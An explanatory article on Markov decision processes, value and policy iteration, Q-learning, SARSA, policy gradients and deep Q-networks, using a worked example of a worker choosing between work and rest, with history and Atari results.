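# Reinforcement learning, inverse reinforcement learning and Markov decision processes as a category of AI techniques

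## Markov decision processes, the model these techniques share

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a problem in which a person or machine makes a series of choices whose outcomes are uncertain. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods for finding good behaviour in such a problem from experience, guided only by a numerical reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the reverse task of trying to infer the rewards behind observed behaviour. Both RL and IRL start from an MDP, which describes the problem but contains no method for solving it.

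### The parts of the model

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook of the field, begin with a division between an agent, which makes the choices, and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. In their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* they draw the line closer to the agent than most readers would. A robot's motors count as environment, and so do an animal's muscles. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, picks an action, receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. An MDP fixes the rules of this exchange with five ingredients:

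- a set of states, each a complete description of the situation at one step;
- a set of actions from which the agent chooses;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward function r(s, a), which assigns a number to each state and action (an average, if the reward itself varies);
- a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that scales a reward down once for every step it lies in the future.

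Conventions for defining a Markov decision process differ slightly. Van Otterlo and Wiering, in *Reinforcement Learning and Markov Decision Processes*, count four parts and introduce the discount factor only when they discuss the agent's goal. Bagnell and Boots, in their lecture notes *Markov Decision Problems*, minimise costs where others maximise rewards. The two approaches are equivalent, since a reward of 10 is a cost of −10. The reward function specifies the goal in the model, but whether anyone could write one that expresses human values is a separate question.

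A worker who decides every day whether to work or rest makes a convenient miniature. She is either rested or tired. Working when rested pays 10, and half the time she ends the day tired; otherwise she is still rested. Working when tired pays only 4, and she stays tired. Resting pays nothing and leaves her rested, whichever state she began in. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is a complete MDP. (It is a close cousin of an example in Sutton and Barto, a robot that collects empty cans and has to decide when to recharge.)

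The name Markov, after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, stands for one assumption, the Markov property. The next state depends on the present state and the present action, and on nothing earlier:

P(next state | present state and action, everything before) = P(next state | present state and action).

In the model, if the worker is tired today, how long she has been tired makes no difference to what happens next. Real fatigue probably does build up, which seems to count against the model. But Sutton and Barto prefer to see the Markov property as a restriction on what counts as a state, so if a description omits something relevant to the future, the modeller has to add it. Bagnell and Boots compare this to classical mechanics, where predicting the motion of bodies takes both their positions and their momenta.

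### Policies, values and the Bellman equation

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Van Otterlo and Wiering contrast it with a plan as older AI research used the term, meaning a fixed sequence of actions from a start to a goal. When actions don't always have the intended effect, a fixed sequence soon stops fitting the situation, whereas a policy covers every state the agent might reach. The worker has four policies that never randomise, because she has two actions in each of two states.

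Comparing policies takes a measure of success. The usual one is the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with each scaled down for its delay:

G₀ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its full value, and a reward of 1 per step forever adds up to 10 instead of infinity. γ can be read as an interest rate. Bagnell and Boots also read it as the probability that the agent survives each step, after which it can earn nothing more if it dies. Other criteria include total reward up to a deadline and average reward per step, but the discounted sum is the most common and the easiest to work with.

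The value of a state under a policy, Vπ(s), is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The Q-value, Qπ(s, a), is the expected return if the agent first takes action a, whatever the policy prescribes, and follows π from then on.

Both quantities involve an endless sum, and a small piece of algebra makes them manageable. Taking γ out of every term after the first gives

G₀ = r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …) = r₀ + γG₁.

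The return from today on is today's reward plus γ times the return from tomorrow on. Now average both sides over the states that tomorrow may bring. For a policy that picks the action π(s) in state s, the result is

Vπ(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) Vπ(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. (If the policy mixes actions, the right-hand side becomes an average over those as well.) The last term relies on the Markov property. Since the future from s′ on does not depend on how the agent got there, one number, Vπ(s′), can stand for all of it. This is the Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman. There is one such equation for each state, all of them linear, and for γ below 1 they have exactly one solution.

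Every finite MDP has at least one policy that does as well as any other from every state at once. Its values, written V∗, satisfy the same kind of equation with the best action in place of the prescribed one:

V∗(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′) ].

The expression in brackets is Q∗(s, a), the Q-value under an optimal policy. An agent that has a table of Q∗ can therefore act optimally by choosing the action with the largest entry for its current state. It doesn't need transition probabilities to do this, so Q-values are useful for learning without a known model.

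### Solving the worker's problem

Planning means computing a policy when the transition probabilities and the rewards are known. The equation for V∗ contains a maximum, so it cannot be solved by ordinary linear algebra. A simple alternative, value iteration, starts with a guess at the values, puts it into the right-hand side of the equation, takes the result as the next guess, and repeats.

Both of the worker's states start with a value of zero. In the first round the future is worth nothing, so only today's pay matters. Working pays 10 when she is rested and 4 when she is tired, while resting pays nothing. The new values are 10 and 4, and working looks best in both states. In the second round, working when rested brings 10 + 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 4) = 16.3, and resting brings 0.9 × 10 = 9. When she is tired, working brings 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6, but resting brings 0.9 × 10 = 9. The values are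 now 16.3 and 9, and the best action when tired has switched from work to rest. A day off costs her 4 in pay but puts her in a state worth 6 more tomorrow, or 5.4 after discounting.

| Round | Rested: work | Rested: rest | Tired: work | Tired: rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 16.3 | 9 | 7.6 | 9 |
| 3 | 21.39 | 14.67 | 12.1 | 14.67 |
| Limit | 68.97 | 62.07 | 59.86 | 62.07 |

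The last row comes from solving the equations directly. If she works when rested and rests when tired, then V(rested) = 10 + 0.45 V(rested) + 0.45 V(tired), and V(tired) = 0.9 V(rested). Substituting the second into the first gives V(rested) = 10/0.145, about 68.97, and V(tired) is about 62.07. Working for one day when tired would lower her return from 62.07 to 59.86, and resting for one day when rested would lower it from 68.97 to 62.07, so the policy is optimal.

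Value iteration converges to these values from any first guess. Suppose two guesses differ by at most some amount e in every state. After one round they differ by at most γe, because each new value contains the old ones only as an average multiplied by γ, and taking a maximum cannot increase the difference. In the worker's case, the error therefore shrinks by at least a tenth per round, and both values take 84 rounds to come within 0.01 of the truth. Yet the policy was already right in the second round, when the values were less than a quarter of what they should be. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this can happen because adding the same constant to the value of every state leaves the best action unchanged, so only the differences between state values affect the policy.

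The solution depends on the discount factor. Solving the same equations for any γ shows that resting when tired is better than working only if γ is above 0.5. A more impatient worker, with a γ below 0.5 but the same pay and fatigue, does best to work every day and stay tired permanently.

### Bellman, Howard and policy iteration

The model came out of operations research, the mathematics of running factories, warehouses and fleets. Bellman began studying multistage decisions in the summer of 1949 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* reprints Bellman's account of how he named the subject. Bellman says he chose "dynamic programming" to hide mathematical research from Wilson, a Secretary of Defense who hated the word "research". The dates do not quite fit, since Bellman had used the name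 in print by 1952 and Wilson took office in 1953.

Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, stated the principle behind the equation: whatever the first decision, the remaining ones must form an optimal policy for the state that results from it. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, studied the recurrence that value iteration repeats, but without a discount factor. He proved that under certain conditions the best total over N stages grows in proportion to N, so a long process has a definite best average per stage. For the worker that average is 6.67 a day, against 4 if she never rests. Lloyd Shapley had already published value iteration in 1953 as a special case of a method for games, but the connection went unnoticed for some time.

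In an early commercial application, Ronald Howard used the model to decide which customers of the retailer Sears, Roebuck should get a catalogue. As Howard (2002) recalled, the model had about 50 states, with transitions every season, and the reward was the profit on a customer's purchases less the cost of the catalogues. The transition probabilities came from the machinery that held the company's address plates. Value iteration, run on a vacuum-tube computer, produced a policy that gave up some immediate profit to reach better states later. The predicted gain was a few per cent, or several million dollars a year, and the results closely matched the prediction when Sears put the policy into practice. The runs were slow, and Howard suspected that one could find the best policy directly.

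His answer, published in a 1960 book, was policy iteration. It alternates between computing the exact values of the current policy from its linear Bellman equations and switching each state to the action that is best given those values. Suppose the worker begins by working every day. Her values are then 50.91 when rested and 40 when tired. Resting when tired would be worth 0.9 × 50.91 = 45.82, which is more than 40, so she switches. The new policy has the values 68.97 and 62.07, no further switch helps, and the procedure stops. *Dynamic Programming*, another chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, gives the proof that this always works. If deviating once from a policy does no harm in any state, then deviating every time does no harm either, because the one-step comparison applies again at each later step. Every round therefore improves the policy unless it is already optimal, and a finite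 MDP has only finitely many deterministic policies. In practice, few rounds suffice. Sutton and Barto's example of a car-rental firm with two locations and room for 20 cars at each has 441 states, and policy iteration reaches the optimum after four improvements. Bellman had sketched a similar idea in 1954 under the name "approximation in policy space". Howard said he had not known of it but acknowledged that his adviser might have.

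### The curse of dimensionality

Both methods visit every state, which becomes impractical as the number of states grows. A round of value iteration takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, and the work of evaluating a policy exactly grows with the cube of the number of states. This is manageable for 50 states, but the number of states multiplies with every variable that describes the situation. Ten variables with 100 possible values each make 10²⁰ states, roughly the number of positions in backgammon, and storing one four-byte number for each would take 400 million one-terabyte disks. Bagnell and Boots count about 2ᵏ × 7 states for Tetris on a board of k cells, or about 10⁶¹ on the usual board of 200 cells, including impossible positions. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. Rawat and Rust cite a 1989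 proof that, when states and actions are continuous, the work needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables for any method. The remaining options are to exploit some special structure in the problem or to accept approximate values, for instance from a formula with far fewer parameters than there are states.

### What the model leaves out

Some real problems break the definition but can easily be made to fit it by adding information to the state. Suppose the employer adds a bonus for every third day of work in a row. The worker's pay now depends on earlier days, so her state ("rested" or "tired") and action no longer determine it. If the state also records how many days she has worked since her last rest or bonus (none, one or two), the reward again depends only on state and action, and the MDP has six states instead of two. Bellman did the same in 1957 for a machine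 that can fail in several ways. His state records how many items the machine has produced since each possible source of trouble was last checked. The state can also include the time left before a deadline. Bagnell and Boots give the example of a losing hockey team that replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, which is sensible with seconds left but foolish at the start.

Van Otterlo and Wiering state the general rule that if the last k states together are enough to predict the next one, a larger state containing all k of them restores the Markov property. This again increases the number of states, which can rise to the kth power of the original number. Any process would be Markov if its state were its entire past, but then no state would ever occur twice, and experience of one state would not carry over to another without a further assumption about which histories are alike.

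An MDP assumes that the agent can see which state it is in, and problems with hidden states are harder. Suppose the worker cannot feel whether she is tired, and her pay, which would reveal it, arrives only at the end of the month. After one day's work from a rested start, she is tired with probability one half. The next morning she makes a slip of a kind she makes on 80 per cent of tired mornings and 20 per cent of rested ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is tired rises to 0.8. A model with hidden states and informative signs like this is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a framework that Karl Johan Åström described in 1965. Enlarging the state also helps here, though less obviously, because the agent can treat its probabilities for the hidden states, called its beliefs, as the state. These probabilities summarize everything useful in the past, so a POMDP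 becomes an ordinary MDP over beliefs, and an action can be worthwhile merely because it gives the agent information. There are infinitely many possible beliefs even with only two hidden states. Exact solutions are usually infeasible, and no algorithm can solve every such problem.

Part of the state may also be visible to the agent but hidden from an observer. An optimal policy picks a single action in each state, unless several actions are equally good. If a tired worker rests on some days and works on others, then, ties aside, either she is not acting optimally or she knows something the observer doesn't, such as that a bill is due tomorrow. According to Rawat and Rust, economists who estimate preferences from choices generally assume that the agent knows something they don't, and treat the unseen part of the state as random.

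Enlarging the state may not be enough when other agents are involved. If the worker shares her tasks with a colleague whose habits are fixed, the colleague is part of the environment. The colleague's condition goes into the state, and the colleague's habits go into the transition probabilities. But if the colleague adapts to what the worker does, those probabilities change whenever the worker changes her policy, so there is no fixed MDP to solve. The best policy then depends on how the colleague will respond. Such problems are stochastic games, the subject of Shapley's 1953 paper. An MDP is a stochastic game with one player.

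## Reinforcement learning and Q-learning

Value iteration and policy iteration need the transition probabilities and the rewards as input. A worker who has just started a job doesn't know how often a day's work will leave her tired or what it pays, and she can only find out by working, resting and noting what happens. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the task of finding a good policy from such experience, which consists of the states an agent passes through, the actions it takes and the rewards that follow. Szepesvári (2009) notes in *Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* that the name also refers to the subfield of machine learning that studies this task.

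### How RL differs from planning and supervised learning

Planning computes a policy from a known model, whereas RL learns one from samples. Sampling is useful when the probabilities are unknown, but Szepesvári points out that exact calculation may be infeasible even when the model is known. In backgammon, the rules and the dice odds are known, but no computer can evaluate all 10²⁰ positions. It can still play many games against itself and learn from the results. Simulators are also often available when usable tables of probabilities are not. For example, a program that simulates rolling a dozen dice and adds them up is easier to write than a list of every total with its probability.

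Supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning, also uses data, but each example comes with the correct answer, such as a photograph labeled with the name of the object it shows. In reinforcement learning, the agent only receives a reward for the action it took. If the worker works when tired, she earns 4, and her pay doesn't show that a day off would have been better. The benefit of a day off also comes only the next day, when she earns 10 instead of 4. After many choices, it can be hard to tell which of them deserve credit for a good result. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, called this the credit-assignment problem in 1961.

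The agent's choices also determine what data it gets. For example, a worker who never rests collects no data on resting. By contrast, a learner trained on a set of labelled photographs has the same data whatever it predicts.

### Temporal-difference learning

It helps to begin with an easier task, estimating the values of a fixed policy. The agent could follow the policy to the end of a run, add up the discounted rewards, and average the totals over many runs. This is a Monte Carlo method. Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead changes the estimate after every step:

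V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ].

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old V(s). The target, r + γV(s′), is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, except that it uses the one next state that occurred instead of averaging over all possible next states. The term in brackets is the TD error, the gap between the old estimate of V(s) and the estimate made one step later. The step size α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of this gap that the update closes. If α is 1/n on the nth visit to a state, V(s) is the plain average of all the targets so far, while a constant α gives recent targets more weight.

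TD learning updates one estimate using another, which is known as bootstrapping. For a fixed policy and suitable step sizes, the estimates still converge to the true values. Sutton and Barto give a small example in which TD learning also makes better use of the data than Monte Carlo averaging. Suppose a process has been recorded eight times. One run goes from state A to state B without reward and ends there with a reward of 0. The other seven start in B, and six of them end with a reward of 1 and one with 0. The value of B is then plausibly ¾. Monte Carlo averaging puts the value of A at 0, because the only run from A earned nothing. TD learning, repeated over the same runs until the estimates settle, puts it at ¾, because A led to B. If the process has the Markov property, ¾ is the better guess, because how the process reached B doesn't affect what follows.

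### The Q-learning update

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities needs Q-values to choose its actions. In his doctoral thesis of 1989, Christopher Watkins proposed a TD rule that estimates the Q-values of the best policy directly:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

The agent keeps a table with one entry for each state and action, and after each step it changes a single entry. The terms are:

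- Q(s, a), the entry for the state the agent was in and the action it took;
- r, the reward it received;
- max over a′ of Q(s′, a′), the largest entry for the state it landed in, which is its current estimate of the best return from there;
- γ, the discount factor, which scales that estimate down by one step;
- α, the step size.

Suppose the worker's table starts at zero, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. Her first three days might go like this:

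| State and action | Reward | Next state | Target | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, work | 10 | Tired | 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10 | 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5 |
| Tired, rest | 0 | Rested | 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 0 + 0.5 × (4.5 − 0) = 2.25 |
| Rested, work | 10 | Rested | 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5 | 5 + 0.5 × (14.5 − 5) = 9.75 |

These sums do not use the probability that work tires her. Resting earned no reward on the second day, but its entry rose because it led to a state where she could expect 5. In this way, later rewards affect the values of earlier actions, one step at a time. The entries are still far below their true values of 68.97 and 62.07. The right action already has the largest entry in each state, but this is partly luck, since two of the four state-action pairs are untried.

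### When Q-learning converges

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the optimal Q-values with probability 1, given bounded rewards and a separate entry for every state and action. There are two further conditions. The agent has to try every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes α₁, α₂, α₃, … for each entry have to satisfy

Σ αₙ = ∞ and Σ αₙ² < ∞.

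The infinite sum ensures that an entry can move any distance from a bad starting value. The finite sum of squares makes the random fluctuations die out. Step sizes of 1/n meet both conditions. Step sizes of 1/n² add up to only about 1.64, so an entry may stop before it reaches the right value. With a constant step size, the table never settles. Even if the worker's table were exactly right, a step size of 0.5 would raise or lower the entry for working when rested by about 1.55 at every update, depending on whether she ended the day tired.

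The proof turns the agent's history into a card game. Each step goes on a card, and the cards form a stack with the newest on top and the initial Q-values at the bottom. To take an action in some state, a player looks down the stack for the first card with that state and action, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state shown on it and continues with only the cards below. On tails, the player discards the card and searches further down. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the initial Q-value, and the game ends.

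The best expected score in this game equals the entry in the agent's table. After the worker's three days, working when rested has an even chance of landing on the third card, which pays 10 and leads to a position worth 5. Otherwise it falls back on the first card, which is also worth 5. The expected score is therefore ½ × (10 + 0.9 × 5) + ½ × 5 = 9.75, as before. As the stack grows, the game's probabilities and rewards approach those of the real problem, and so do its Q-values.

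Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, gave a more general proof that Q-learning converges. The proof uses the fact that each round of value iteration shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, and that Q-learning takes noisy, partial steps in the same direction, one entry at a time. Tsitsiklis noticed that the earlier proof implicitly fixed in advance which entries would change and by how much. His proof also covers an agent that uses what it has learned to decide what to try next, which is how nearly everyone uses Q-learning.

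Neither theorem gives the number of steps needed. Both also require the Q-values to be stored in a table. Watkins had shown that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations, and the same difficulty arises when a neural network replaces the table.

### Exploration

Watkins and Dayan argue that when outcomes are random, no method could guarantee an optimal policy without trying every action in every state forever. Suppose a worker instead always takes the action with the largest entry in her table. The table starts at zero, and she happens to work on her first tired day. The entry for working when tired rises to 2, while the entry for resting stays at 0. So she works the next day and every day after that, and the entry for working climbs towards 40. She never learns that resting when tired is worth 62.07 to someone who acts well afterwards.

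An agent therefore has to divide its time between exploiting what it knows and exploring alternatives. The usual simple method is ε-greedy choice, in which the agent takes the action with the largest entry with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the worker takes the worse-looking action on 5 per cent of days, because half of her random choices are the better-looking action.

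The simplest problem that requires exploration is a bandit, an MDP with only one state. It is named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, and the agent must learn which of several levers pays best on average. Sutton and Barto tested three agents on 2,000 randomly generated bandits with ten levers each, for 1,000 steps. An agent that never explored found the best lever in only about a third of the problems and received an average reward of about 1 per step, out of a possible 1.55. With ε = 0.1, the agent usually found the best lever but could never pull it more than 91 per cent of the time. With ε = 0.01, it learned more slowly but would eventually have done better. Lowering ε over time combines some of the advantages of both.

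Another way to encourage exploration is to start with entries that are too high. If the worker sets every entry to 200 at the start, twice what 10 a day forever would be worth, the first try of any action lowers its entry, so the untried actions look better. This only encourages exploration early on, so it doesn't help much if the job changes later.

### On-policy and off-policy learning

Rawat and Rust point out that unless ε shrinks to zero, the policy a Q-learning agent follows is necessarily worse than the one it is trying to learn. Q-learning is therefore an off-policy method, meaning that it estimates the values of the optimal policy from the behaviour of a different one. An on-policy method estimates the values of the policy the agent is following, including its exploration.

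SARSA is the on-policy counterpart of Q-learning. Its update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where a′ is the action the agent really takes next. The name spells out the five items in the formula: state, action, reward, state, action. On the worker's second day, Q-learning credits resting with the value of the best action available the next morning. SARSA has to wait and see what she does. If she works, the entry rises to 2.25 as before, but if she explores by resting again, it stays at 0.

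Sutton and Barto compare Q-learning and SARSA on a grid where an agent must walk from a start to a goal along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. With ε fixed at 0.1, Q-learning learns the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and a random step occasionally takes the agent over. SARSA learns a longer path away from the edge and earns more reward during training, because its values include the effect of the random steps. If ε gradually falls to zero, both methods arrive at the shortest path.

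SARSA's dependence on behaviour also makes it harder to analyse. Singh and colleagues, who proved that it converges, observe that a convergence proof for an on-policy method has to specify the exploration in more detail than one for an off-policy method. To reach the optimal policy, a SARSA agent has to reduce its exploration over time, but slowly enough that it never stops trying every action in every state. Q-learning can separate exploration from learning, and can even learn from a record of someone else's behaviour if the record covers all the actions.

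### Model-free and model-based learning

Q-learning and SARSA are model-free because they never estimate the transition probabilities. A model-based method estimates both these probabilities and the rewards, then plans as if the estimates were correct.

The difference can be large. In her first three days, the worker worked twice when rested and ended up tired once, so she estimates that probability as ½. She also saw that resting restored her. Solving the Bellman equations for the two actions she has tried gives the exact values, 68.97 and 62.07, where Q-learning had reached 9.75 and 2.25. She was somewhat lucky, because if she had stayed rested on both working days, she would have concluded that work never tired her and put the value of being rested at 100. Watkins and Dayan warn that trusting an estimated model can be harmful early in learning. Tsitsiklis concedes that Q-learning is wasteful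 because it uses each piece of information only once.

An agent can also store its past steps and apply the Q-learning update to them repeatedly. Watkins and Dayan note that repeating this without limit amounts to planning with the estimated model. Sutton's Dyna method combines real steps with steps simulated by a learned model. In a maze with 47 positions, plain Q-learning needed about 25 trips to the goal to get close to the best route, while Dyna with 50 simulated updates per real step needed three. When a shortcut opened later, the basic Dyna agent kept to its old route because its model did not include the shortcut, so further planning kept producing the same route. A version with a bonus for actions it had not tried recently found the shortcut.

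### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, whereas all the methods so far derive it from values. The policy is a formula π(a | s, θ), whose parameters θ are a list of numbers that determine the probability of each action a in state s. These methods aim to move θ in the direction that raises the expected return J(θ) fastest, which is the gradient ∇J(θ).

The expected return is an average over all possible episodes τ, or complete runs, J(θ) = Σ P(τ)G(τ), where G(τ) is the return of the run. Since the derivative of ln x is 1/x, the gradient of P(τ) equals P(τ)∇ ln P(τ), and therefore

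∇J(θ) = Σ P(τ) G(τ) ∇ ln P(τ).

This is again an average over episodes, so the agent can estimate it by running some. P(τ) is a product of transition probabilities and action probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum. The transition probabilities do not contain θ, so they vanish from the gradient. The agent can also leave out rewards that came before an action, because the action had no influence on them. What remains is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. After an episode, the agent makes this update for every step t:

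θ ← θ + α Gₜ ∇ ln π(aₜ | sₜ, θ).

Gₜ is the return from step t onwards. With discounting, there is a further factor of γᵗ. The gradient points in the direction that makes the action more probable, and the return scales the step.

For the worker, a single parameter θ sets the probability of resting when tired to 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is ½ at θ = 0. At that point ∇ ln π is ½ for resting and −½ for working. If the return is 62 after resting and 60 after working, an update after resting changes θ by +31α, and one after working changes it by −30α. On average θ rises by 0.5α, which is the right direction, but individual updates vary widely around this average.

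Subtracting a baseline from the returns reduces this variation. With a baseline of 61, the returns become 1 and −1, and both updates move θ by +0.5α. The average update is the same as before, but the two updates no longer differ. Some noise always remains in practice because real returns vary for other reasons too. Any baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged, because action probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero and the baseline contributes nothing on average.

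A natural baseline is an estimate of V(s). An actor–critic method also replaces the return with r + γV(s′), so the TD error takes the place of Gₜ and the agent can learn before the episode ends. This introduces some bias whenever the value estimates are wrong. The RL methods that now train language models descend from REINFORCE.

### Origins in animal learning and control

The word "reinforcement" comes from the study of animal learning. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike formulated his law of effect, which says that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in a given situation if satisfaction follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a machine that would learn from pleasure and pain signals. Arthur Samuel's draughts program of 1959 used a form of temporal-difference (TD) learning. In the early 1960s Donald Michie built a noughts-and-crosses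 player out of matchboxes, one for each position, with coloured beads for the possible moves. He drew a bead to choose each move, and added or removed beads after the game according to the result.

For decades this work on trial-and-error learning had little contact with Bellman and Howard's work on control. Many researchers moved into supervised learning, sometimes without noticing, because they still spoke of rewards and punishments. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton returned to trial and error around 1980, starting from models of animal conditioning, and Watkins's thesis then joined TD learning to the theory of MDPs. Reinforcement learning has since influenced the study of the brain in turn. In the 1990s several groups pointed out that the activity of dopamine neurons closely resembles a TD error. The Association for Computing Machinery gave Barto and Sutton the 2024 Turing Award, the best-known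 prize in computer science, for "developing the conceptual and algorithmic foundations of reinforcement learning" (ACM, 2025).

### Cases at the boundary

Bandit problems are the simplest form of RL. They have no transitions to learn and no delayed consequences, which removes half of what makes RL difficult. The agent must still explore, and it receives a reward for its action instead of being told the correct one.

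Value iteration is harder to classify. Sutton and Barto call any effective way of solving RL problems an RL method, which includes value iteration, though they admit that this feels "a little unnatural". The narrower usage is more informative. It classifies value iteration as planning, because value iteration takes the probabilities and rewards as given and collects no experience. This distinction depends more on the kind of input than on the formula, and some cases fit both categories. For example, a programmer who has the full model of a problem can use an RL algorithm for planning by drawing random samples from the model and applying the Q-learning update to them.

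Evolutionary search tries a set of complete policies, keeps those with the highest returns, varies them at random and repeats. It needs no model and learns only from sampled rewards, so it solves the RL problem. But it ignores which states the agent visited and which actions it took there. If a policy does well, the search keeps every part of it, including its choices for states that never came up. This hardly matters for the worker's four policies, but 20 states with two actions each already allow more than a million deterministic policies, and information about individual steps becomes valuable. Sutton and Barto leave evolutionary methods out of RL for this reason, though they grant that these methods have an advantage when the agent cannot observe the full state. Someone who defines RL by the problem it solves would have to include them.

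## Deep reinforcement learning, from Atari games to language models

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) is reinforcement learning in which a neural network represents the policy, the values or the model of the environment. It is useful when there are too many states for a table of Q-values. The Atari 2600, a games console of the 1970s, has a screen of 210 × 160 pixels in 128 colours. Suppose a program shrinks the picture to 84 × 84 pixels and takes the last four frames as the state. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10⁸⁴⁹⁶ possible states. The agent would hardly ever see the same state twice, and a table has no useful values for a state until the agent has visited it.

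A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, that turns an input such as a picture into one or more outputs. All states share the same parameters, so when the agent learns something in one state, its estimates for similar states change too. This makes learning possible in large problems, but Q-learning is no longer guaranteed to converge.

### The deep Q-network

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to estimate Q-values directly from the screen. Their deep Q-network (DQN) has fewer than 700,000 parameters. It takes the last four frames as input, because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving, and outputs a Q-value for each of the 4 to 18 actions available, depending on the game. In principle, the state is the whole sequence of screens and actions, which makes the game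 an MDP, and the four frames are a practical substitute.

Training adjusts θ to reduce a loss, the average squared gap between the network's estimate and the Q-learning target:

L(θ) = average of [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) ]².

If the game ends at this step, the target is just r. The parameters θ⁻ are an older copy of θ that stays fixed while θ changes. If a table replaces the network, reducing this loss step by step amounts to the ordinary Q-learning update.

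Two additions make the training more stable. One is a replay memory, which stores the most recent million frames of experience. Each update uses 32 steps drawn from it at random. Random samples are more varied than successive frames, which are nearly identical and therefore inefficient to learn from in order. The memory also lets the agent use each step many times. Without it, the agent's current preferences would determine the data it learns from. If moving left looked best, most new data would come from the left of the screen, and if the preference switched to the right, the data would switch too. Mixing data from many past policies weakens this feedback loop, but it requires an off-policy learning method, which is one reason for using Q-learning.

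The other addition is the target network, the separate copy θ⁻. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues explain in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015) that without it, the estimate and its target can push each other up. Successive states look alike, so an update that raises Q(s, a) often raises the Q-values of the next state, and the target rises with them. The 2015 version copies θ into θ⁻ only after a set number of updates, so the target stays fixed between copies.

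### The Atari experiments

The 2013 experiment used the same network design and learning algorithm for all seven games. Each agent trained on 10 million frames and chose a new action on every fourth frame. In Space Invaders it chose on every third, because the lasers blink and would have been invisible at intervals of four. During training, every gain in score counted as 1 and every loss as −1, so the agent couldn't tell a large gain from a small one. The human expert's score is the median after about two hours of play on each game.

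| Game | Random play | DQN, average | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

DQN beat the expert on three games and the earlier RL methods on all seven, although those methods relied on features hand-designed for Atari. It was far behind the expert on Q*bert and Seaquest, which Mnih and colleagues attributed to these games needing long-term strategies.

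The 2015 experiment extended this to 49 games, with 50 million frames of each, or about 38 days of play. DQN outperformed the best existing RL methods on 43 games. On 29 it reached more than 75 per cent of a professional games tester's score, on a scale where random play counts as zero. The title's "human-level" refers to this threshold, which is fairly modest because the tester had about two hours of practice per game. In Breakout the agent learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall and send the ball behind it. It made little progress on Montezuma's Revenge, which again demands long-term planning. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, performance fell severely without the replay memory.

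### Why value estimates can diverge

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses an example from earlier work by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy to show what can go wrong when states share parameters. There are two states and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The first state leads to the second, which nearly always leads back to itself. The estimated value is w for the first state and 2w for the second, so both estimates depend on the single parameter w.

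Suppose w = 1, γ = 0.9 and the step size is 0.1. In the first state the target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the estimate is 1, so the update raises w to 1.08. That also raises the estimate for the second state to 2.16, which raises the next target. If the agent updates only the first state, w grows by 8 per cent each time and passes 2,000 within 100 updates. An update in the second state multiplies w by about 0.96. An agent that learns from the states as they occur spends most of its time in the second state, so w shrinks to zero, as it should. If the agent updates both states equally often, w still grows by nearly 4 per cent per pair of updates.

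The growth depends on three things at once:

- function approximation, because with a table the first state's update would leave the second state's value alone;
- bootstrapping, because a target made of actual returns would be zero;
- off-policy learning, because under on-policy learning the second state would get enough updates to correct the error.

Sutton and Barto call this combination the deadly triad. DQN has all three ingredients, and yet it learned to play.

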